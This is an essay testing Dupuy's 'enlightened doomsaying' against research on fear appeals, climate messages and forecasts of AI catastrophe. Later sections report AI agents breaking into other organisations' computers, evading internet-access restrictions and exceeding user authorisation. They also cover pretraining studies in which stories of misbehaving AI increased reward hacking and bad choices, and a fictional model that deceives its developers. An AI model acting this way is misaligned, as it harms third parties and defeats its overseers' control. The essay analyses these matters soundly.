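Dupuy's method depends on the claim that people who regard a disaster as certain will do more to prevent it than people who regard it as only possible. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments with frightening messages, but few compare the effects of these two beliefs.

A town council could tell residents that a flood is possible, likely, or certain. A resident who hears that it is possible can assume it will miss her. If she hears that it is likely, she has a stronger reason to prepare but can still hope. If she hears that it is certain, she may prepare or give up, while Dupuy wants her to try to stop it. People often use the word "doom" for all three messages, so they cite evidence about one in arguments about another.

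### What frightening messages do

Most of the evidence concerns fear appeals, which describe the harm that will come to people if they don't follow the message's advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, using d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

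The average effect was modest (d = 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message came closer to the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour than about 61 percent of the comparison group. In the 71 samples where researchers also measured fear, the messages had a much larger effect on fear (d = 1.00).

Messages worked better when they also assured people that they could do what the message advised, or that doing it would help. The average d was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one. These averages come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways. But an anti-smoking experiment by Wong and Cappella, which the analysis includes, found a similar pattern. The threat had almost no effect on people's intentions when the message gave weak assurance (d = −0.01), and a large effect when it gave strong assurance (d = 0.81). This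 fits Dupuy's observation that communities recognise a risk only as far as they think solutions exist. It also fits the story of Noah, whose neighbours know where to find a man building an ark, and so have a possible way to survive the flood.

Messages that stressed only how terrible the harm would be had no reliable effect on behaviour (95 percent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.42), while messages that also stressed that it could happen to the reader did have one (0.24 to 0.63). The intervals overlap, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports Dupuy's view that people can know how bad a disaster would be without feeling that it concerns them. Another result is less helpful to him. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24).

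Fear appeals also worked better for actions that people take once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than for actions they must repeat, such as exercising (0.21). This difference is a problem for Dupuy's method, which requires people to stay vigilant for decades.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, but critics argue that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The results also may not carry over to the disasters that worry Dupuy. About four fifths of the samples in the meta-analysis concerned health, where a smoker who quits protects her own lungs, whereas a household that burns less oil does almost nothing to protect itself. In about four fifths of the samples, researchers measured the effect on the same day as the message.

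People may also intend to act but not do so. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that as many people got a tetanus vaccine without the frightening message as with it.

All this evidence concerns conditional warnings, because a fear appeal by definition describes what will happen to people if they ignore the advice. Dupuy wants to replace these warnings, but so far they have a better record than he suggests.

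### Doom and the climate

Research on climate messages comes closer to Dupuy's main example. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 kinds of message or exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One group read "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change, while a control group read a passage from a literary text.

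The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a climate message on social media, and effort on a dull task. In that task, participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each page they completed paid for planting a real tree.

The gloomy messages increased willingness to share by 12.1 percent, more than anything else the study tested. But they reduced tree planting, which took more effort than sharing, and lowered support for climate policies among people who started out sceptical or unsure.

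The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. The team also considered whether vivid consequences made planting a few trees seem futile, but couldn't tell which explanation was right.

Members of the team later presented the study on Resilience, a website about sustainability, as a way to measure the impact of "climate doomerism". But a message about climate change can be very gloomy without saying that catastrophe is certain. The experiment compared a gloomy message with a literary passage, so it couldn't separate the effect of certainty from the effect of bad news.

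The nearest thing to Noah's performance is an experiment by Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), which presented the future to 1,654 American parents as if it were already real. Some parents read a factual climate report. Others read an AI-written letter presented as coming from either an unnamed person in the future or their own future child. Compared with the report, both letters made parents feel more for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or donations to an environmental charity.

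In the 63-country study, people who *wrote* a letter to a child who would read it in the future supported climate policies 2.6 percent more. This was the largest gain in policy support, but it was small, and the letter writers also planted fewer trees. They had to describe what they were doing about climate change now, which is close to Dupuy's idea of imagining how our descendants will judge us. Perhaps people have to do the imagining themselves, but the two studies used different comparison groups, so their results can't be compared directly to test this.

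Other experiments confirm that opinions are easier to change than behaviour. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages* summarises a test on 13,000 Americans in which climate messages shifted beliefs but not donations. Sinclair and colleagues (2025) tested 17 strategies in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act* (2025), all their participants accepted that humans cause climate change, so they were the people Dupuy describes, who know about the threat but do little. Telling them the size of their carbon footprint did not motivate them to change.

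### Nobody has tested Dupuy's message

Critics of climate "doomism" define it as the belief that it is too late to act and that collapse is inevitable. *I have no future* argues that this belief causes despair, which undermines action and harms mental health. It is a comment article and reports no experiment. Surveys would not settle the matter either, because people who don't want to change how they live have a motive to say that it is too late.

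Dupuy rejects this fatalism too, because he holds that people's own actions produce the catastrophe. But a listener could easily confuse the two views, and the experiments don't show how often that happens.

The studies above tested warnings that a harm is possible and, to some extent, the effect of making it seem likelier. None of them told one group that a catastrophe was certain and gave another group the same facts as a probability. Researchers more often compare bad futures with good ones. For example, *Can you picture it* (Troy and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered American experiment, tested how depictions of both kinds of climate future affect people's intentions.

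Researchers could easily design a direct test. They would give four groups the same flood forecast and the same advice about defences, but tell the first group that the flood was possible, the second that it was likely, and the third that it would come whatever anyone did. The fourth would hear Dupuy's version, that the flood is already part of the future and that the town is causing it. Researchers would then offer everyone the chance to do an unpleasant task that paid for sandbags.

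Ethics may explain why nobody seems to have done this. Vlasceanu and colleagues decided not to deceive their participants, and telling people that an avoidable flood is certain looks a lot like deception. A doomsayer who tells the public the same thing faces the same problem.

Dupuy's diagnosis of disbelief could also discourage action, because someone who accepts it may conclude that nobody else will ever act and that her own effort would be wasted.

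### The quarrel with the collapsologists

In 2015 Pablo Servigne, an agronomist by training, and Raphaël Stevens published *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse"). They argued that industrial civilisation is heading for collapse and called the study of this prospect collapsology. They drew on Dupuy's work, but he disowned them.

Declerck and Macraigne (2025) explain in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time* that Dupuy accuses Servigne and Stevens of closing the future by treating collapse as a certainty guaranteed by scientific data and models. Dupuy agrees that people will take a catastrophe seriously only if it appears inevitable. But he insists that some indeterminacy must remain, or people will sink into a paralysing fatalism.

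Critics can easily turn the charge of fatalism against Dupuy, whose projected time contains only one future. His defence is epsilon, which gives people a reason to keep the accident rare. In theory, this separates him from a forecaster who says that the data guarantee collapse, which leaves people nothing to do about it. But a reader who hears from both that catastrophe is inevitable would have trouble telling which of them leaves room for action. If the danger of fatalism is psychological, it depends on how readers respond to the message, and Dupuy has no evidence that they respond better to his version.

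The collapsologists also have an advantage over Dupuy, whose paradox arises only for people who want to prevent the disaster. They mostly want people to prepare for collapse, for example by building local communities that can feed themselves. Preparing for a flood doesn't make the forecast of the flood false, so people can believe that the flood is certain and still have a good reason to act.

Declerck and Macraigne consider the dispute largely unfounded. They think Servigne and Stevens misunderstood Dupuy when they borrowed from him, and that he misunderstood them when he rejected their work. They propose another approach, using a distinction between events and situations from Gaston Berger, who pioneered foresight studies in France. A flood, for instance, is an event, while living on a flood plain is a situation. People who see collapse as a situation they are already in may not need to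 decide whether some future event is certain.

### Who has to believe?

Even if Dupuy's message worked on individuals, those with the power to change course would also have to share his conception of the future. He concedes that enlightened doomsaying "is not a blueprint for political action". *Diabolical Diagramming* reports the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas's observation that Dupuy never translates his ideas into politics. People who notice how hard the method would be to carry out might do nothing and hope for luck.

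*Diabolical Diagramming* adds a story from the American writer Douglas Rushkoff. Five wealthy men, one of whom was building an underground bunker, had invited him to speak about the future of technology. They spent an hour discussing how to control their guards after a collapse, when money would be worthless and the guards might turn on them.

The story is only an anecdote, but it is awkward for Dupuy. These men believed in the catastrophe, and they responded by spending money to protect themselves. An oil company that became convinced of climate disaster might likewise sell as much oil as it could before governments stepped in. Overcoming disbelief would not help in such cases and might make things worse.

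Dupuy's best answer is that in some disasters no private refuge would be worth having. A president who starts a large nuclear war would probably lose his own country, so he and his enemies have good reason to dread the same future. Climate change does its harm slowly and unevenly, and the people who profit most from fossil fuels may suffer least. The coordination objection is therefore much stronger when Dupuy applies his method to the climate than when he applies it to nuclear weapons.

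*Diabolical Diagramming* instead draws on Gilles Deleuze to argue that several futures compete within the present and that the outcome is not yet settled. People who face powerful opponents can therefore try to disrupt the forces that pull towards catastrophe. One example is the protest movement Extinction Rebellion's advice on blocking a road in a way that encourages the delayed drivers to join in. The hope is that small disruptions will spread, but the paper offers no evidence that they do.

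This is a branching future, which Dupuy blames for complacency. The paper replies that its intended audience already fears that defeat is almost certain and needs to hear that the outcome is open. That seems right, and it suggests that no single picture of time will motivate everyone, since complacent people may instead need to hear that the danger is real.

### The Doomsday Clock

In *L'Horloge de la fin du monde* (2021), Defilippi proposes the Doomsday Clock as a working example of enlightened doomsaying. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses the clock to show how close humanity is to destroying itself, with midnight standing for the end of civilisation. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb helped to found the magazine in 1945. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the clock for its June 1947 cover and set it at seven minutes to midnight because she thought it looked right.

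The Doomsday Clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after American and Soviet thermonuclear tests, and at seventeen minutes in 1991, when the superpowers signed a treaty to cut their arsenals. The *Bulletin* has explicitly taken climate change into account since 2007. It moved the clock to 100 seconds in 2020, 90 in 2023, 89 in 2025 and 85 in January 2026, the closest to midnight it has ever been.

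Defilippi gives three reasons for calling the clock enlightened doomsaying. It is meant to close the gap between what people know and what they believe, by turning complicated dangers into an image anyone can grasp. It combines expert judgement with fear, and he quotes Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the magazine's founders, who wanted to "frighten men into rationality". Its countdown also makes people look at the present from the point of view of the end.

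The first two reasons are convincing, but they would also apply to a good fear appeal. The third is weaker, because the clock's hands can move back. One of the *Bulletin*'s slogans was "Turn Back the Clock", which makes sense only if midnight may never come. Noah tells his neighbours that they are already dead, but the clock, though drawn as a countdown, is only a warning that people are in great danger.

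Defilippi calls the clock a successful example, mainly because it has kept up with new threats and appeals to both reason and emotion. He doesn't claim to have measured its effect on the public or governments, and he says researchers still need to study its cultural and media impact. So there is no good evidence that the clock has made anyone safer, or that decades of alarm have weakened its credibility.

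The Doomsday Clock may have lost some of its force as a warning. It has stood near midnight for most of its life without a catastrophe, so people may conclude that the danger was imaginary. The hands also have little room left to move. In 1953 the *Bulletin* could signal alarm by moving them a whole minute, but now it moves them by a few seconds, which few people could interpret. And since the setting is a collective judgement rather than a probability, nobody can check it as they would a forecast. In 1991 the hands moved back partly because the scientists were convinced that the world was changing for the better, before anyone had carried out the nuclear arms cuts.

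Defilippi also worries that governments might use a permanent countdown to disaster to justify sacrificing individual freedom for the survival of humanity. He calls this "despotic" catastrophism.

Other campaigners have copied the countdown and added a date. In September 2020 artists turned a large digital clock in Manhattan into a Climate Clock, which counted down the 7 years and 103 days they said remained before warming became irreversible. That put the deadline at about the end of 2027. If the artists keep to that date, they will then have to tell people either that it is too late, as doomists do, or that the deadline was wrong.

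## Do forecasts of AI catastrophe work as enlightened doomsaying?

Neither Dupuy nor anyone else seems to have applied his method to artificial intelligence in print. That is a little surprising, because he wrote a history of cybernetics, *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000), and criticised engineers who want to redesign minds. But his essays on catastrophe cover only climate, collapse and nuclear war, so we have to compare warnings about AI with his prophecies directly to see whether they are alike.

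In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), Dupuy returns to Jonas's formula that people prophesy doom so that it won't come true. Most people who warn about AI share that purpose, but few of them announce the disaster as part of the actual future, as enlightened doomsaying requires.

### A story with two endings

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an American company automates its own AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. By autumn 2027 the company's researchers suspect that their newest model is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings. If the committee keeps using the model, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030, and if it slows down, humans keep control.

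This is a decision tree, which is how Dupuy pictures occurring time. Kokotajlo and his colleagues said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything. They offered prizes for rival scenarios and later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found that measurable quantities had moved at very roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. In the story, AI systems outperform the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, that would take about 35 months and happen around March 2028.

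A prophet who wants to be proved wrong has no use for this kind of grading. But the grading covers only the part of the story before the disaster. Nobody can yet grade the prediction of deaths in 2030, and it could never be tested if a real committee chose to slow down.

Some readers have taken the story as a prophecy anyway. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes it as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. This reading has some basis, since Kokotajlo has put the chance of catastrophe at around 70 percent, but it leaves out one of the story's two endings. According to a commenter on the online essay *Consider chilling out in 2028*, such misreadings arise because writers concentrate on the futures in which AI arrives soon, since those are the ones that require action now, and the public concludes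 that they confidently predicted an early arrival.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, describe a similar shift. They use the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" for the way people come to treat an if-then scenario as a fact. So readers can respond to a forked story as if it described a fixed future, although its authors never meant it to. The authors then face Dupuy's problem without having chosen it, because people will hold them to a date they offered as one possibility. The essay's author thinks that if 2028 arrives with more alarming signs but no doom, people in the AI risk community should ask whether something other than the danger is keeping them so frightened.

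### Certain, if anyone does it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sound more like Noah. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. They think this outcome is easy to predict but its date is not, just as it is easy to predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt but hard to predict where each molecule will go.

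Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but they don't think anyone has to build one. Governments could agree not to, and the two propose a treaty under which nobody could run more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring. Their warning is like a bottle label that reads "if you drink this, you will die," which can keep people from drinking and still be true.

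But the warning can motivate prevention only among readers who think superintelligence might be built and could still be stopped. Readers who are sure that nobody will build it have nothing to fear, while those who are sure that somebody will, whatever governments do, can conclude that everyone will die, which is the fatalism that Dupuy rejects.

Yudkowsky came closer to treating doom as fixed in his essay "Death with Dignity", posted on 1 April 2022. He wrote that survival was unattainable and that people should help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent, or from 50 to 67 percent, roughly doubles the odds and adds one unit of dignity. The odds rise whenever the chance does, so if the effects of two projects are known, both measures rank them the same way, and using dignity changes only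 how worthwhile the work feels to someone who expects to lose.

Yudkowsky inverts Dupuy's epsilon by taking as fixed a future that is mostly doomed and leaving a small chance of survival in it, to keep people working. His version doesn't ask anyone to believe something they think is false, but a reader who started out hopeful could well become less active after reading it. He also hedged, ending the essay by remarking that it was of course an April Fools' joke, or rather a preview of what he might have to say later.

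### Doom as a number

Many people express their fear of AI as a probability, called P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and notes that there is no standard way to calculate it. "Doom" usually covers extinction, permanent loss of control over humanity's future, or the collapse of civilisation.

Blanc (2026), in *L'IA va-t-elle tous nous tuer?*, cites the best-known figure, a median of about 5 percent among 2,778 AI researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed, and calls it a real risk but not a fate. The figure depends on how the question is worded. Grace's team got 5 percent when they asked about AI advances causing extinction or a similar loss of power. When they asked other respondents about the same outcome coming specifically from humans failing to control AI, the median was 10 percent,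 even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

Blanc says that extinction requires an AI with real autonomy, lasting goals and the ability to act in the physical world on a large scale, as well as the failure of every safeguard at once. If each of these four conditions has a 50 percent chance, given the earlier ones, the estimated risk of extinction is 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 41 percent, so modest disagreements about each condition lead to very different estimates.

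Bareis and colleagues complain that such figures make speculation look precise and turn authors into experts. The complaint is fair, but a vague word like "possible" hides the disagreement altogether. A more specific fault is that hardly anyone says whether their number allows for people's reactions to the danger. A researcher who says "10 percent" could be warning about the risk if we carry on like this, or making a forecast that already takes those reactions into account.

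Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, added a deadline. He put the chance that AI will exterminate humanity by the end of the decade at 10 percent, according to *IApocalypse* (Durano, 2026). People can score this forecast only if humanity survives, and survivors in 2031 will have to give Coxon a worse score than someone who said 1 percent. Survival wouldn't refute him, though. Someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible should then lean towards the lower one by only 52 percent to 48.

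P(doom) is also poorly suited to fears of gradual decline. Dupuy suggested in *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (2022) that people should perhaps fear a long downward spiral more than one great disaster. Blanc likewise ranks a gradual loss of control among the more realistic dangers of AI. In a slow decline, a forecaster has no single event to assign a probability to, and a doomsayer like Noah has no day of disaster to mourn in advance.

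*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, also bears on Dupuy's diagnosis that people know about a coming catastrophe but don't believe it will happen. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such ideas. The survey can't show whether unfamiliarity caused the lack of worry, because people who find the subject silly won't read about it. But some experts seem calm because they don't know the arguments, and an ordinary explanation could change that.

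### A warning from a man who makes the rain

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. The news agency ANI reported that he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

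This is a conditional warning with a plan that makes sense only if the outcome is open. It also differs from Noah's prophecy because Amodei runs one of the companies whose products worry him, while Noah had nothing to do with the flood. Listeners can reasonably ask why Amodei doesn't stop. He answers that coordination is needed, since a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one.

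### Forecasts that feed a race

A forecast of AI catastrophe could help cause the disaster it predicts. Like Merton's two nations arming for war, AI companies and governments may hurry because each expects the others to.

Suppose two firms can each be careful or race. If both are careful, each gets 10. A firm that races against a careful rival gets 8, because haste is risky. If both race, each gets 4, and a careful firm whose rival races gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival will race, the expected payoff is 10(1 − q) for being careful and 8(1 − q) + 4q for racing. Being careful is better as long as q is below one third. The firms' choices therefore depend on the forecast of the rival's behaviour. If both believe the rival is 20 percent likely to race, both are careful, and if both believe it is 50 percent likely, both race.

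Now suppose both firms learn that if either of them races, the danger lowers both their payoffs by 3. A firm now does better by racing only if it thinks its rival is more than 56 percent likely to race, up from 33 percent, so a warning about AI does encourage restraint. But a firm that is certain its rival will race still does better by 4 if it races too, however large the shared danger is. The warning can therefore work only on people who think the others might also hold back.

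*AI 2027* conveys both messages, describing how dangerous a race would be and also a rival who steals and races. J. D. Vance, the American vice president, told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read the paper and was worried. When his interviewer asked whether the United States might pause, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. One interview doesn't show that the story changed his mind in either direction, but Vance was worried about the danger and still reasoned as the firms do.

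Some writers have recommended the race outright. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, forecast superintelligence within about a decade and argued that the United States had to get there before China. A commenter on the online post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* thinks that such proposals, made in the name of safety, very likely increase existential risk. Nobody can measure this effect, because the companies had strong commercial reasons to hurry anyway. A forecast of speed seems more dangerous to publish than a forecast of harm, and anyone who publishes both should probably put as much effort into working out how rivals could verify each other's restraint as into the forecasts.

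### Machines trained on stories about bad machines

Forecasts of AI catastrophe could also help cause one by becoming training data for AI systems. A language model learns by predicting text, some of which describes AIs that lie and seize power. When a developer trains the model to act as an AI assistant, the model may draw on those descriptions. The researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025.

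Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on text that differed mainly in what it contained about AI. They gave the models situations in which an AI could act well or badly. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45 percent of the time. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered that to 31 percent. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51 percent, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 percent. The differences shrank but didn't disappear after the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

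Researchers at Anthropic had found something similar in January 2025. They wrote artificial documents with the claim that the company's model, Claude, often cheats on its tests, but included no examples of how to cheat. Models trained on these documents cheated more, though standard training afterward removed the most severe cheating.

In another case, an early version of Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4 sometimes brought up details of a fictional company that researchers had invented for an experiment on deceptive AI, according to the model's system card (May 2025).

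So the effect is real in small models, but it is a weak reason for doomsayers to stay silent. In Tice and Radmard's experiment, extra stories of bad AIs raised the rate of bad choices by only 6 points, while good examples lowered it by 36. A developer worried about doomsayers' warnings can add good examples to the training data, and can leave the warnings out while people remain free to read them. Choosing a bad option in a written scenario is also very different from doing harm in the world.

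An AI model needn't believe that AI will destroy humanity, or believe anything, to reproduce the conduct that a text describes. This mechanism differs from any in Dupuy or Merton. Merton's depositors ruin their bank because they believe a rumour that it is insolvent.

### What headlines about extinction do

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, call this the distraction argument and treat it as one of the main objections in the popular press.

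*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present harms, or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. Participants remained much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

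This result is encouraging for Dupuy's method, but incomplete. A headline can make people worry more about an unprecedented disaster, which he thought ordinary warnings could hardly do. But it doesn't make the disaster as real to them as the troubles they already see, and worrying about it is very different from supporting a costly law. The experiment also measured public concern, while Bareis and colleagues are more troubled by how lawmakers and researchers divide their time, which, apparently unlike worry, is limited.

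Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument that humans will have many chances to intervene before an AI becomes uncontrollable. An enlightened doomsayer who took up AI would naturally target this argument, because it closely resembles the complacency that Dupuy blames on occurring time. But one can answer it without a new theory of time, by asking who would intervene at each point and whether they would want to.

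Repeated alarms may also wear out their audience. Il Foglio's *Waiting for the AI Tartars* (2026) counts at least nine predicted AI apocalypses in a single summer and compares the alarmists to the hero of Dino Buzzati's novel *The Tartar Steppe*, who wastes his life in a fortress watching for an enemy. The novel is an odd choice for this argument, because the Tartars do come, when the hero is too ill to fight. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* argues that the warnings should matter less to policy because they are so similar to older religious prophecies. But the resemblance helps explain why people tell such stories, and is not evidence about whether AI is safe.

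### Do companies act only after the event?

Dupuy says that before precaution became a principle, governments waited for the catastrophe and then acted. AI companies have behaved in a roughly similar way. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. It collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no leading company stopped. In the summer of 2026, two leading companies paused part of their work within weeks of discovering that their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

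The advance commitments had been weakening. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The race model would predict this of a firm that expects its rivals to keep developing.

In mid-July OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, and it paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned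 training run on hold until 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a restriction on its internet access. By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India reported that this incident triggered the pause, while the Associated Press connected the pause to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of a newer model, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised.

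Companies were often slow to disclose what their AI systems had done. Senioractu's column *L'IA pourrait nous tuer, dit un lanceur d'alerte* reports that OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had forced its way into a public health statistics portal. It also reports that Google acknowledged in mid-September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that its model had entered three companies' systems in May.

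Taken strictly, Dupuy's claim fails here, because the companies acted before any catastrophe happened. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model after tests is ordinary prevention. A weaker version of the claim holds up better, since no company stopped in 2023 in response to an argument about the future, and the pauses began only when something had visibly gone wrong. The comparison is imperfect, because the systems of 2026 were far more capable than those of 2023, and years of warnings may have taught the companies how to interpret what they saw. The companies also had an interest in not breaking into other people's computers, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

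Some governments haven't waited either. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety tests, but the governor vetoed it. The agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is weaker than that bill. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

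Like measles outbreaks, the incidents were small failures that people could learn from, and they frightened the companies more than any description of the worst case had. Dupuy thought that fear of nuclear war had to come from the future, but at least some of the fear of AI has come from what happened last July.

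## Is enlightened doomsaying a better guide to AI risk than cost-benefit precaution?

In 2026 two leading AI companies paused work after their systems did something alarming. Anyone who wants to act earlier has to decide how much to give up to prevent a disaster that may never come. Economists usually settle such questions with cost-benefit analysis, and several have applied it to AI. Dupuy instead asks people to start from the disaster and treat it as fixed.

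### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) supposed that AI would raise economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, but with a one-time chance of killing everyone. He then worked out how large that chance could be before people should refuse AI.

The answer depends mostly on how much people gain from getting richer when they are already well off, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption raises a person's wellbeing by the same amount. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing never exceeds a fixed limit, however much a person consumes.

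Jones values a year of an average American's life at six times what that person consumes in a year. With a risk aversion of 2, his formula makes the future under normal growth worth 325 times a year's consumption. Fast growth raises this to 341.7, a gain of about 5 percent. People should therefore accept a risk of extinction in exchange for fast growth only if that risk is below 4.9 percent (1 − 325/341.7). If AI made everyone infinitely rich tomorrow, the future would be worth 350, and the limit would rise only to 7.1 percent.

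These limits are very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. The acceptable chance of extinction is 35 percent with a risk-aversion coefficient close to 1, but only 1.9 percent with a coefficient of 3. In a later set of slides, Jones (2025) put the limit at "2% or less" for coefficients of 2 or 3. In a simpler version of the model, the danger lasts as long as people keep using AI. With a coefficient of 1 and a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, they should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should stop using it immediately.

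Longer lives change the result more than wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk at a coefficient of 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. If people also care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, the acceptable risk exceeds 90 percent.

This is the strongest version of the argument that delaying AI leads to deaths. But Jones compares using AI now with never using it, whereas a pause only postpones the benefits. On his assumption, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.5 percent of the people alive, or 40 million out of 8 billion. Counting only people now alive, a one-year pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. A pause would easily meet that threshold if it let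 researchers fix a serious fault, but not if it achieved nothing.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each individual's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and for them a smaller reduction in risk would justify the pause. He adds that waiting may be best if the risk is falling. An online extension of his model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, calculates the best length of pause, and with its code corrected, some pause is optimal in some cases. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) discusses Jones's work alongside that of Acemoglu and Lensman, who also found that it may be best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and adopters don't bear all of them.

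### How much to spend on safety

If companies are going to build AI anyway, the question becomes how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, which threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of Americans. They gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP in response. American regulators value a life at about 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than GDP per head.

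His main case assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even though the people in the model don't care about future generations, he finds that they should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

Halving the assumed risk lowers the recommended spending to 8.3 percent of GDP. It is 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 percent if people care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones also drew the uncertain quantities at random ten million times, with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The average recommended spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. In about two thirds of the draws people should spend at least 1 percent, and in a third they should spend nothing.

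Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Jones's rule of thumb is to spend only if the value of the lives at stake, measured in years of GDP, times the effectiveness of the spending is greater than 1. In his main case the product is 3, so the rule supports spending unless the risk is below roughly a third of 1 percent.

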